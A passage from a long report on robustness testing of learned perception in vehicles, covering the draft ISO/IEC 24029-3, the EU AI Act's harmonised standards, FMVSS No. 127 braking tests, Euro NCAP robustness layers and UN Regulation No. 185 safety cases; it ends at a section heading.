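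The third method estimates the probability that a random disturbance breaks the rule, and compares it with a critical probability. Plain sampling becomes slow when failures are rare, so the draft points to techniques from reliability engineering. One of them, multi-level splitting, approaches the failure in steps. Let *m* be the amount by which the strongest wrong class outscores the correct one, so that the network fails when *m* is above zero. With rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

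P(m > 0) = P(m > L₁) × P(m > L₂ | m > L₁) × … × P(m > 0 | m > last level)

A failure probability of one in a million then becomes a product of six factors of about 0.1, each of which the tester can estimate from perhaps a thousand samples. With plain sampling, the tester would need about ten million samples to observe ten failures. The method works best when near-failures lead gradually to failures. It can miss a small group of failing inputs that has no near-failures around it. ISO accepts that such estimates can produce counterexamples but no guarantee.

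Some other suggestions in the draft are weaker. It treats low entropy in a network's outputs as a sign of robustness, where

entropy = −Σ p(class k) × log₂ p(class k)

A classifier whose only classes are car and truck, and which labels a dog a truck with 99% confidence, has an entropy of about 0.08 bits out of a possible 1. It looks very robust by this measure. ISO is more cautious about two further methods, which estimate the smallest disturbance that changes a decision and the curvature of the network's outputs, and recommends them only for comparing networks.

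### Three kinds of test data

The draft requires developers to document and justify how they chose their data, and sorts the data by how normal and abnormal conditions relate:

- A **common dataset** is an ordinary collection that resembles the data expected in use. The tester creates the abnormal conditions by altering it, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did with ImageNet photographs.
- **Instance-level contrastive data** consist of pairs, one normal and one abnormal, which should differ only in the condition under test. A street scene with and without simulated fog is such a pair.
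- **Set-level contrastive data** consist of two separate collections, which may differ in size and origin. The condition under test must be the main difference between them.

These definitions alone would rule out some tempting comparisons. Cityscapes and BDD100K differ in country, camera and labelling as well as weather, so a drop in performance from one to the other could not measure robustness to rain. ACDC's paired images come closer, but the pairs are not minimal because people and cars moved between the two drives.

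The normal half of a contrastive dataset must represent the intended domain. For the abnormal half, the draft calls for data that represent the condition under test but does not specify how severe that condition has to be. It recommends, but does not require, that developers describe and justify the intensity of each disturbance (in ISO's vocabulary, a "should" rather than a "shall").

### Testing again after release

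Developers must test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as rain at night. If they convert the network to less precise arithmetic for the car's computer, the draft recommends checking that the converted network still meets its limits. This partly addresses the concern that the tested version is not the deployed one, which also arose with SMIRK.

Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent its actual use and test the network on them against the same limits as before release. It chooses the interval according to the risk. If the network keeps learning, each updated version must be tested on both the old and the new data, so that the organisation notices if, for example, performance improves in rain but worsens in snow. A later re-evaluation repeats the original verification and documents how the network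 and its surroundings have changed.

Labelling is the expensive part of testing learned perception. Sakaridis and colleagues needed 3.3 hours to label each picture taken in bad weather, so labelling 1,000 new pictures every quarter with the same care would take about 13,000 hours a year. A developer could use label-free stability tests instead, with the drawback already described. The draft does not specify how much of each kind of testing is enough.

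### How two developers can both conform

Suppose two developers build pedestrian detectors for roads with occasional fog. The first simulates fog with a visibility of 600 metres, in which a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 78% of the original contrast. Its test allows the detection rate to drop by up to 5 percentage points, and the rate falls from 98% to 95%. The second simulates fog with a visibility of 60 metres, in which the same pedestrian keeps 8% of the contrast. Its test allows a drop of up to 3 points, and the rate falls from 98% to 96%.

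Both developers fixed their limits beforehand, documented their data and gave reasons, so both can state that they followed ISO/IEC 24029-3. Yet the first developer's detector might miss nearly everyone in fog as dense as the second developer's. An assessor could object that the draft requires tests to cover the domain "as much as possible". The first developer could reply that local weather stations rarely record denser fog, and the draft gives no number that would settle the dispute. It also sets no general minimum for the number of test images, so the statistical strength of the two results may differ just as widely.

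Developers also have some leeway in when they set the limit. They may postpone it from the planning stage to the design stage, where they set it in view of a "baseline performance evaluation". A developer who has seen that the network loses 7 points in fog could then find reasons to set the limit at 8, which the network already meets.

The committee does not deserve all the blame, since no single limit could suit speech recognition, heart monitoring and pedestrian detection. It is also useful to require developers to set and justify limits before testing. SMIRK's safety case, which records a pass against 3% where the written requirement was 1%, would have been harder to write under such a rule. A further layer of standards for particular uses is missing. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes this case for the European AI standards, arguing that robustness depends on which aspect of performance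 has to stay stable, against which disturbances, and in what environment. It proposes a general standard with more specific layers on top. For pedestrian detection, such a layer could specify fog densities, distances and minimum detection rates.

### A worse detector that passes

The limit on the drop has a flaw that careful data selection cannot remove. Here are two invented detectors, with a limit of 5 points:

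| | Detected in clear weather | Detected in fog | Drop | Missed in fog, per 1,000 | Limit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99% | 93% | 6 points | 70 | Fails |
| System B | 85% | 83% | 2 points | 170 | Passes |

System A is better in both conditions, and in fog it misses fewer than half as many people. It fails because its higher score in clear weather makes its drop larger. Its developers could make it pass by lowering its clear-weather score to 97%, since a score of 93% in fog would then be a drop of only 4 points. A detector that never finds anybody would pass under any limit, because its drop is zero.

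Adding a minimum for absolute performance fixes this problem. A would meet a requirement to detect at least 90% of pedestrians in fog, but B would not. The minimum has to apply in fog, because B would still pass if the only requirement were, say, 80% in ordinary conditions. The draft treats performance in typical conditions as a separate quality from robustness. It does not prevent a developer from adding such a minimum, but the drop method does not require one.

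If the developer adds the minimum and keeps the limit on the drop, A still fails on the drop and B now fails on the minimum. Fog multiplied A's misses by seven and barely changed B's, so A may deteriorate faster in fog denser than the test fog. That is a reason to investigate A further, but not a good reason to prefer B. For a safety case, it seems best to derive the minimum from the hazard, as Hawkins does for stop signs, and to respond to a large drop with more tests rather than use it to decide acceptance.

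### The TÜV Austria catalogue

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning with the Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue's three core demands: a precise statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

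A statistical definition, like an operational profile, fixes how often each permitted condition occurs as well as listing the conditions. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in fog. System A then has an overall miss rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 7% = 1.3%, and system B has one of 15.1%. Almost any sensible minimum rejects B, so the problem with drops does not arise.

Independent sampling also prevents developers from choosing fog conditions that favour their system. Schweighofer and colleagues report that their audits found test data that had leaked into training, inadequate domain definitions, neglected biases and missing controls for drift. The draft ISO standard is less strict on this point and calls for developers to keep test and training data independent in content as far as is reasonably practical.

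Averages over the domain can still hide a dangerous condition. A third detector that misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog has an overall miss rate of about 1.5%, close to A's, but it misses almost three times as many people in fog as A does. Only about 150 of 3,000 randomly sampled encounters would be foggy, so an independent sample is an inefficient way to find this problem. A developer would do well to use independent samples for the overall claim and also test fog deliberately, with a separate minimum. The auditors also have to judge which minimum suits which risk, so the catalogue moves part of the decision from the developer to the auditor but doesn't reduce it to a fixed number.

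### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article lists redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It sets no test or numerical threshold, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking bodies.

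Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is optional, as with EASA's acceptable means of compliance. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 24029-3 does not create this presumption by itself. CEN and CENELEC would first have to adopt it or incorporate it into their own standard, and the Commission would have to publish the reference. A TÜV Austria certificate does not create the presumption either.

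The harmonised standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only the standard for quality management systems had been published. The robustness standard is at a much earlier stage. In an interim guide, Spain's AI agency AESIA still expected a joint standard on accuracy and robustness. The committee has since split the two, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project, EN 18229-5. If the accuracy standard covers ordinary conditions and the robustness standard covers only drops in performance, it is possible that neither will set a minimum for performance in fog.

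A draft standard for computer vision, prEN 18281, is further along. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18281 Artificial Intelligence*, it covers metrics and other ways of measuring the quality of a vision system's results, with requirements for how testers apply them. DIN (2026) published the draft for public comment in April, and the Luxembourg government's *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) listed it as still in development in July. A common way to compute detection rates would help assessors compare results, even if every manufacturer still chose its own images.

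CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to save time by letting some AI standards skip the final formal vote after a successful public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the next version, so an error that a commenter finds could remain in a standard that already carries a presumption of conformity.

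The legislators also gave manufacturers more time through an amendment in July 2026. The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. These dates are fixed, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so the requirements will apply whether or not the standards are ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

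### The products that the Act reaches

Article 15 does not apply directly to most of the systems that need learned perception to avoid a collision:

| Product with learned perception | Do the high-risk requirements apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Medical devices | Yes, from 2 August 2028, if the device needs an outside conformity assessment |
| Machinery | No, since the 2026 amendment |
| Cars and other type-approved road vehicles | No, vehicle law applies |
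| Certified aircraft and their equipment | No, aviation law applies |

Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that the recent amendment took AI in products under the Machinery Regulation out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Act has applied indirectly to vehicles and aircraft from the start, by requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain further rules under vehicle and aviation law. The aviation sector is also developing its own AI rules.

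The same network can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on its use. A pedestrian detector in a car falls under vehicle law, but the same detector may count as critical infrastructure under Annex III if a city installs it at a junction as a safety component of traffic management. Article 15 would then apply from December 2027. The carmaker can still follow ISO/IEC 24029-3 and put the results in a safety case, but whether the car may be sold depends on the tests and approvals in vehicle law.

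## Track tests for automatic emergency braking

US law on which cars may be sold includes a fixed public test of automatic emergency braking, which depends on perception. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS No. 127), which requires new cars and light trucks to brake by themselves when they are about to hit another vehicle or a pedestrian. The standard sets the test scenarios and limits, which ISO/IEC 24029-3 leaves to the developer.

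### What the car has to do

The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, describes six pedestrian tests. In the table, overlap is the point on the car's front that would hit the mannequin if the car did not brake. An overlap of 50% is the middle of the front, and 25% is a quarter of the car's width from the right-hand side.

| Scenario | Mannequin | Overlap | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
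|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right | Adult, 5 km/h | 25% | 10–60 | Day |
| Crosses from the right | Adult, 5 km/h | 50% | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Crosses from the left | Adult, 8 km/h | 50% | 10–60 | Day |
| Steps out from behind parked cars | Child, 5 km/h | 50% | 10–50 | Day |
| Stands in the road | Adult | 25% | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Walks ahead of the car, in the same direction | Adult, 5 km/h | 25% | 10–65 | Day and dark |

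The dark tests take place once with low beams and once with high beams. The car passes only if it warns the driver and never touches the mannequin. A car that slows from 60 to 5 km/h before contact fails, even though a real pedestrian would probably survive the impact.

Tests with another vehicle ahead take place in daylight, at up to 80 km/h if the driver does not brake and up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes moderately. Two more tests check for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the braking in either test.

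The child scenario leaves perception very little time. The parked cars can be as close as 2.2 metres to the middle of the test car's path, a distance the child covers in about 1.6 seconds. When the child emerges from behind them, a test car travelling at 50 km/h is about 22 metres away. If it can brake at 9 m/s², it needs 10.7 metres to stop, so the system has roughly 0.8 seconds to detect the child and apply the brakes.

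Unlike an image benchmark, a track test includes the whole car. It would have counted SMIRK's two collisions as failures. It is weak statistical evidence, however, because the text allows no failures but doesn't specify a number of runs. One successful run shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in that scenario is below 95%. Five successful runs lower the bound to 45%. Manufacturers still need a large margin, because a car that avoids contact in 99% of independent runs has only a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure.

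### Why the test has to be repeatable

*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a final rule from NHTSA, explains that a 1966 law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms. Objectivity matters because no American authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Instead, the manufacturer certifies that the car complies, and NHTSA may later buy one and test it. If the manufacturer and NHTSA could get different results from the same car, the manufacturer would not know whether its certification was valid.

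A federal appeals court held in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972) that a test must be capable of giving identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings instead of opinions. The court sent back a rule on airbags and similar protection because the government had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. For emergency braking, NHTSA therefore specified the mannequins and the dummy vehicle in detail, including how they appear to cameras and radar, relying largely on ISO standards.

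### What the procedure leaves out

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Light | At least 2,000 lux, or at most 0.2 lux | Everything in between, such as dusk and street lighting |
| Sun | Other positions | Driving towards or away from a sun less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the car's line of travel |
| Weather | Dry and clear, 0–40 °C | Rain, snow, fog, smoke and frost |
| Road | Dry, even and nearly level | Wet or broken surfaces |
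| Surroundings | Only the objects in the scenario, within 7.4 metres of the car's path | Bridges, overhead signs and ordinary roadside clutter |
| Sensors | Clean | Dirty or covered |

The test includes only one of the four adverse conditions in the ACDC images, night. Suppose a manufacturer tests its car in drizzle and NHTSA tests it in a downpour, and the car hits the mannequin only in the downpour. The manufacturer could blame the rain, and NHTSA could hardly prove otherwise. Testing only in dry weather avoids this dispute. But changing weather makes results hard to repeat partly because it changes what the sensors record, which is what an OOD test is supposed to examine.

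A broader test could still be repeatable. The standard includes darkness by setting a maximum light level, and testers can choose any speed within a range. NHTSA could include low sun in much the same way, since the standard already defines it by two angles. Rain and fog would be harder. Sprinklers and fog chambers can produce them, but NHTSA would have to specify droplets and visibility closely enough for two laboratories to get consistent results, and show that the test was practicable.

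The exclusions also limit what the car must do on the road. The general requirement to brake for vehicles at up to 145 km/h and for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h applies only under the test conditions. On a literal reading, a car could meet the standard without ever braking for a pedestrian in the rain.

One requirement resembles OOD detection. The system must continuously check for malfunctions, including poor performance caused by a covered sensor, and warn the driver with a light if it finds one. This requirement clearly applies to mud on a camera, but less clearly to a clean camera in fog.

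The procedure does cover the most common conditions in fatal crashes. According to NHTSA, 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, and 72% of fatal rear-end crashes happen in clear weather. A safety case would still need other evidence for the 28% of fatal rear-end crashes that don't happen in clear weather, and for pedestrians in bad weather.

### Failures in rain, at night and under bridges

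In 2021 the American Automobile Association simulated rain by spraying the windscreens of four cars as they approached a stationary dummy vehicle. The cars hit it in 17% of runs at 40 km/h and 33% at 56 km/h. The water was on the windscreen and not the road, so the likely cause was an impaired camera image rather than a loss of grip.

A pedestrian's clothing also affects how well these systems work. In tests published in 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing in the dark, varying its clothing and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did not recognise a mannequin wearing reflective strips, which road workers wear so that drivers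 will notice them. SMIRK also had most trouble with a construction worker, although for a different reason. Three models are too few to show how common the problem is, but two systems on sale had it.

Crash records are consistent with pedestrian braking systems being weaker at night. A 2022 IIHS study, which NHTSA cites, estimated that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%, but found no reduction on dark roads without street lighting.

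False alarms can also depend on conditions that the test procedure excludes. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a 2026 article for truck drivers, gives examples of needless braking that include reactions to the shadow of an overpass and to guardrails on a bend. FMVSS No. 127 does not cover heavy trucks, but cars drive under the same bridges, and the standard does not allow testing beneath them.

### A deadline that may move

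Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule soon after its publication. In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in the scenario with the hidden child and rejected the other requests in an amending notice of the same title. The carmakers' association went to court in January 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

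Vehicles built from 1 September 2029 must comply, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years. The public can still comment on the proposal and the 2029 date remains in force for now, although the headline of the agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled.

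The agency's reason is that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Two years earlier, NHTSA had justified the rule partly on the grounds that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the mannequin, even above the test speeds then in use. Avoiding it repeatedly in some scenarios is much easier than never touching it in any of them. In the proposal, as quoted by Land Line, NHTSA warns that manufacturers might be unable to certify their cars and therefore to sell them. In a statement reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

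The darkness tests have exposed a weakness before the rule applies to any car. They also show why a regulator may hesitate to add harder conditions to a test that can keep cars off the market.

### Euro NCAP from 2026

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tests new cars and publishes star ratings for buyers. Because a poor rating may hurt sales but does not prevent them, Euro NCAP can award partial credit, accept some of the manufacturer's own results and try out test conditions that would be hard to defend in court.

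However, a rating cannot guarantee a minimum level of performance. NHTSA, which runs a similar consumer programme, reports that only about 65% of new vehicles met its emergency-braking tests for a vehicle ahead. For a safety case, the result for each scenario is more useful than the star rating, because a good score elsewhere can offset a weak one.

Euro NCAP made robustness part of its crash-avoidance score in January 2026. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues explain that systems tuned to narrow test conditions can score well but do worse after small, realistic changes. Euro NCAP's laboratories had seen this inconsistency.

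The new assessment gives each scenario a standard range and an extended range of speeds and impact points. The scenario in which a car brakes in front of the tested car used to have four test cases, all at one speed combination and one impact point. It now has eleven speed combinations and seven impact points. The assessment also adds "robustness layers", which change the scene or the movements without altering the basic scenario.

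For frontal and lane-departure collisions, about 80% of the points are for the standard range, 10% for the extended range and 10% for the layers. Frontal collisions are worth 60 of the 100 crash-avoidance points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. The layers in frontal tests are therefore worth about six points, a fairly weak incentive.

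Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives 20 variants of the pedestrian tests. The mannequin may walk at 8 km/h or start 25% closer to the car's path. Testers may place a dark SUV, a bin, four bollards, two bicycles or a second pedestrian near its path. They may also use a street-light pole (23 cm thick), a traffic-light pole (12 cm) or a sign pole (7 cm). In two variants, an oncoming car's headlights shine at the camera at night.

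None of these variants involves rain, fog, low sun or unusual clothing. Palao and colleagues reproduce an early draft of the test matrix that included all four. Candidate tests had to be relevant to real crashes, challenging for current systems and repeatable on a test track. The need for repeatability may well have ruled out weather here too, although no law required it.

### How much the manufacturer reports

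Euro NCAP runs only some of the combinations itself. For the layers that test a system's decisions and control, the manufacturer predicts the car's performance, for example from simulation or its own tests. Euro NCAP then draws verification tests at random from the standard range, and draws one layer for each scenario to apply in those tests. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that layer for the scenario, and the remaining tests continue without the layer.

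Suppose a manufacturer's predictions are too optimistic for 10% of the possible tests. Five tests chosen at random would have a 41% chance of including at least one of those, and ten would have a 65% chance. A spot check can therefore deter widespread exaggeration but may easily miss an isolated weakness.

Points for robustness also require a minimum level of ordinary performance. A consistently bad detector therefore can't earn them, although it can pass ISO/IEC 24029-3's limit on how far performance may drop.

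### Designing to a known test

A manufacturer can pass a published test without cheating and still not solve the wider problem. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a crash test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and the ratings improved. In 2016 the IIHS repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The IIHS responded by adding a passenger-side rating.

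A developer could similarly train an emergency braking network on thousands of images of the official mannequins, whose appearance is public, and improve its track results more than its detection of real people. The risk is apparent even without a documented case, because Mintun and colleagues found the same pattern with image corruptions that resembled the training data.

Choosing test conditions at random from a published set makes such tuning harder. FMVSS No. 127 already does this for speed, so a manufacturer has to prepare for the whole range. However, random choice is somewhat unfair between cars. Suppose car A fails two of ten equally likely layers and car B fails one. If each car gets its own random layer, there is an 8% chance that A passes and B fails, although B is better. Giving both cars the same layer would be fairer, but the second manufacturer might learn the choice in advance.

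Undisclosed variants are a better test of unfamiliar conditions because the developer cannot train for them, but a manufacturer may fairly object to losing points over a requirement it had no chance to read. Each variant also stops being secret after its first use, and if the testers replace it, they can no longer compare new cars directly with old ones. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a consumer rating. In American vehicle law, a secret test would conflict with self-certification, because a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with a requirement it does not know.

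ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes how Euro NCAP has started to check on real roads how accurately cars recognise speed limits. These drives include worn signs, bad light and confusing junctions, but no two drives are the same, so a small difference between two cars may be due to traffic or weather. The method suits speed-limit signs because they are common and misreading one in a supervised test is harmless. Testers can't check emergency braking this way, because they would have to drive at pedestrians. Their field evidence has to come from reports of needless braking and from crash records, which accumulate only after the cars are on the road.

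## UN Regulation No. 185: approval of automated driving by safety case

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree common rules for vehicles, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both cover automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task within a stated ODD. Some of these systems ask a person to take over in certain situations, and others need no driver at all. Neither text covers systems that a human has to supervise. Both rely on a safety case rather than a fixed test like the one FMVSS No. 127 uses for automatic emergency braking, which leaves a human driver in charge.

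### One set of requirements in two legal forms

The two texts share their technical content but belong to different treaties (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

| | Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Examples of users | European Union, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country may put into national law |
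| Who reviews the safety case | The approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |
| Status in early December 2026 | Governments can still object | Established by the June vote |

The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation will enter into force six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

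The GTR puts less pressure on governments. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start the process of bringing some or all of it into national law. A party that finds it cannot do so gives its reasons in writing.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The first requirement is a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which the manufacturer finds and controls risks over the whole life of the driving system. Auditors examine these procedures.

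The manufacturer then writes a safety case for the driving system itself. Its top claim is that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver and creates no unreasonable risk. The rules do not set a numerical level of safety for that driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises proposed guidance on this in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The guidance would let each manufacturer explain how it determines the driver's level of safety, and it presumes no single approach to be better than the others. A manufacturer might, for example, compare crash rates or model how quickly an attentive person reacts.

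The evidence must cover normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures such as a broken sensor. Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The manufacturer must describe how it finds and selects test scenarios, including those in which the car has to abandon normal driving and bring itself to safety. It must also state the method, metrics and targets it uses to judge whether the tests cover the ODD and its boundaries.

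Simulation, track tests and road tests all count towards that coverage. The assessor looks at their combined result and judges whether the tests suit the safety case, particularly in their coverage, consistency and relevance.

### No perception test and no pass mark

None of these paragraphs names a perception test, a dataset or a minimum detection rate, and the omission was deliberate. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Numbers appear elsewhere. For example, a drafting proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* sets a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in an annex of the GTR, but that figure concerns the car's movement,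 not its perception.

Foretellix, whose product measures scenario coverage, describes coverage as a pass/fail criterion. An assessor can reject a safety case if its tests leave out foreseeable conditions. But the manufacturer chooses both the metric and the target, so two companies' coverage figures may not be comparable. Foretellix's claim that miles driven do not count as evidence also goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which include real-world testing.

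An invented example shows how much the choice of metric matters. A manufacturer divides its ODD into five kinds of weather (dry, drizzle, heavy rain, fog and snow) and four kinds of light (day, dusk, night with street lighting and night without), which gives 20 combinations. It tests all five kinds of weather by day and under street lighting, but tests dusk and unlit roads only in dry weather. This covers 12 of the 20 combinations, or 60%. If the manufacturer had divided light only into day and night, counting dusk as day, the same tests would cover all ten combinations, even though the car had never been tested in fog on an unlit road.

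Under guidance proposed by the European Commission and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors could judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills shown, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, and by how these depend on one another. According to a footnote, no single item is enough. Assessors could therefore notice if a manufacturer had varied the weather but never the traffic, though the guidance doesn't specify how finely to divide weather conditions.

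### When a test environment is credible

Much of the evidence will come from simulation, because testers cannot rely on rare situations occurring on a track. The rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. Two weeks before the June vote, a proposed amendment to the GTR added a requirement that manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

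The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles divides the credibility of a simulation into five properties, which make a useful checklist. They fit an artificial image benchmark quite well, since software that adds fog to a photograph is a small simulator. An assessor could apply them to Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with simulated fog.

| Property | What it means | Applied to Foggy Cityscapes |
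|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and the risks of using it | It adds fog of moderate density, but no water on the lens |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | Do detectors miss the same pedestrians in real fog? |
| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound | A wrong distance for an object gives it the wrong amount of fog |
| Usability | What training and experience its users need | Would two laboratories get the same score from the same network? |
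| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the ODD and the assessment | It cannot support a claim about fog with 60 metres of visibility |

Accuracy is the hardest property to establish, and it limits how much a manufacturer can gain from running more simulations. Suppose testers draw scenarios at random from the operational profile. A car that fails in reality either fails in the simulation too, or passes there and fails only in reality. So

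P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulation passes, reality fails)

If 30,000 simulated runs produce no failure, the first term is below about 0.01% with 95% confidence. To estimate the second term, testers have to repeat some scenarios with a real car. If they repeat 300 and the car never fails one it passed in simulation, that term is below about 1%. The real failure rate is then below 1.01%, with at least 90% confidence because either 95% bound could be wrong. Ten times as many simulated runs would lower this limit only to 1.001%, while ten times as many real runs would lower it to 0.11%.

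A manufacturer could fairly object that this treats all scenarios alike. If engineers know that their simulator reproduces dry roads well and fog badly, they can do most of the real runs in fog and argue separately for each condition, though they still need real fog or a substitute shown to behave like it.

### How a published benchmark could enter an approval

The simplest option would be for the applicant to put a benchmark result in the safety case. For example, a robotaxi company in a foggy coastal city might report its camera network's score on the foggy images in ACDC, a Swiss collection of road scenes in bad weather. On coverage, the assessor would note that there are only about 1,000 of these images, from a few days' driving, and none show fog at night. On relevance, the assessor would ask how ACDC's camera differs from the robotaxi's, and how a score for labelled pixels relates to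 missed pedestrians. If the robotaxi also carries lidar, the company has to explain in the safety case how much, if anything, depends on the camera network. Checking consistency means comparing the score with the company's other results. If performance drops by 20 points on ACDC but not at all in the company's own foggy drives, the difference has to be explained.

The assessor would also need to know which version of the network was tested, when the company set its pass mark, and whether the training data included ACDC or similar images. An applicant that bought the driving system from a supplier may not know what was in the training data. Britain's October 2026 paper on approving driving systems separately from vehicles lists the withholding of information as one possible problem (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

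An authority could also ask for a test. Assessors may run confirmatory tests to check the safety case, and the European Commission has proposed guidance on choosing these tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Under that proposal, the choice would depend on the system, its operational design domain (ODD) and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests could be virtual if the toolchain can support them, and could take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

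A benchmark of still images is poorly suited to this purpose. If thick fog is outside the ODD, the right response may be to slow down and stop, which a detection score would not measure. The assessor would need to know the correct behaviour for each image as well as the correct label. Recorded images also do not change when the car brakes, and because they are public, the manufacturer may have trained on them.

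A perception benchmark may be unable to score an end-to-end driving system, in which a single AI model performs the entire task from perception to decisions and may not produce a list of detected pedestrians. Japan raised such systems with the UN drafting group in October 2026, citing limited insight into their decisions and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the issues first and then considering specific requirements. Testers could add fog to the camera images in a simulator that responds to the car's movements, and count collisions instead of missed objects. The credibility of the simulated fog would matter just as much.

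Finally, a benchmark could appear as an example in the official guidance. Drafters settled nearly 60 requests for changes to the guidance in July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 for its possible adoption, so Regulation No. 185 may be in force for several weeks before the guidance is adopted. The example would not be binding, but many applicants would probably copy it, since an assessor could hardly dismiss a test that the guidance recommends. The assessor would therefore need to know which claim and ODD the example was meant for, and whether the test had become too easy for newer networks.

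In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system as an alternative to tests of this kind. Authorities would check how a company handles its data, develops and verifies its models, and controls changes. They would not need test procedures for particular AI products or have to approve each updated model again, which is attractive because models are updated often. An audit of procedures can show that a company tests every new version, but not that the latest version still recognises people in fog. Rerunning the same benchmark after each update is an easy way to detect such a failure, and may be the best use for a published test in this system.

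### The dispute over flexibility

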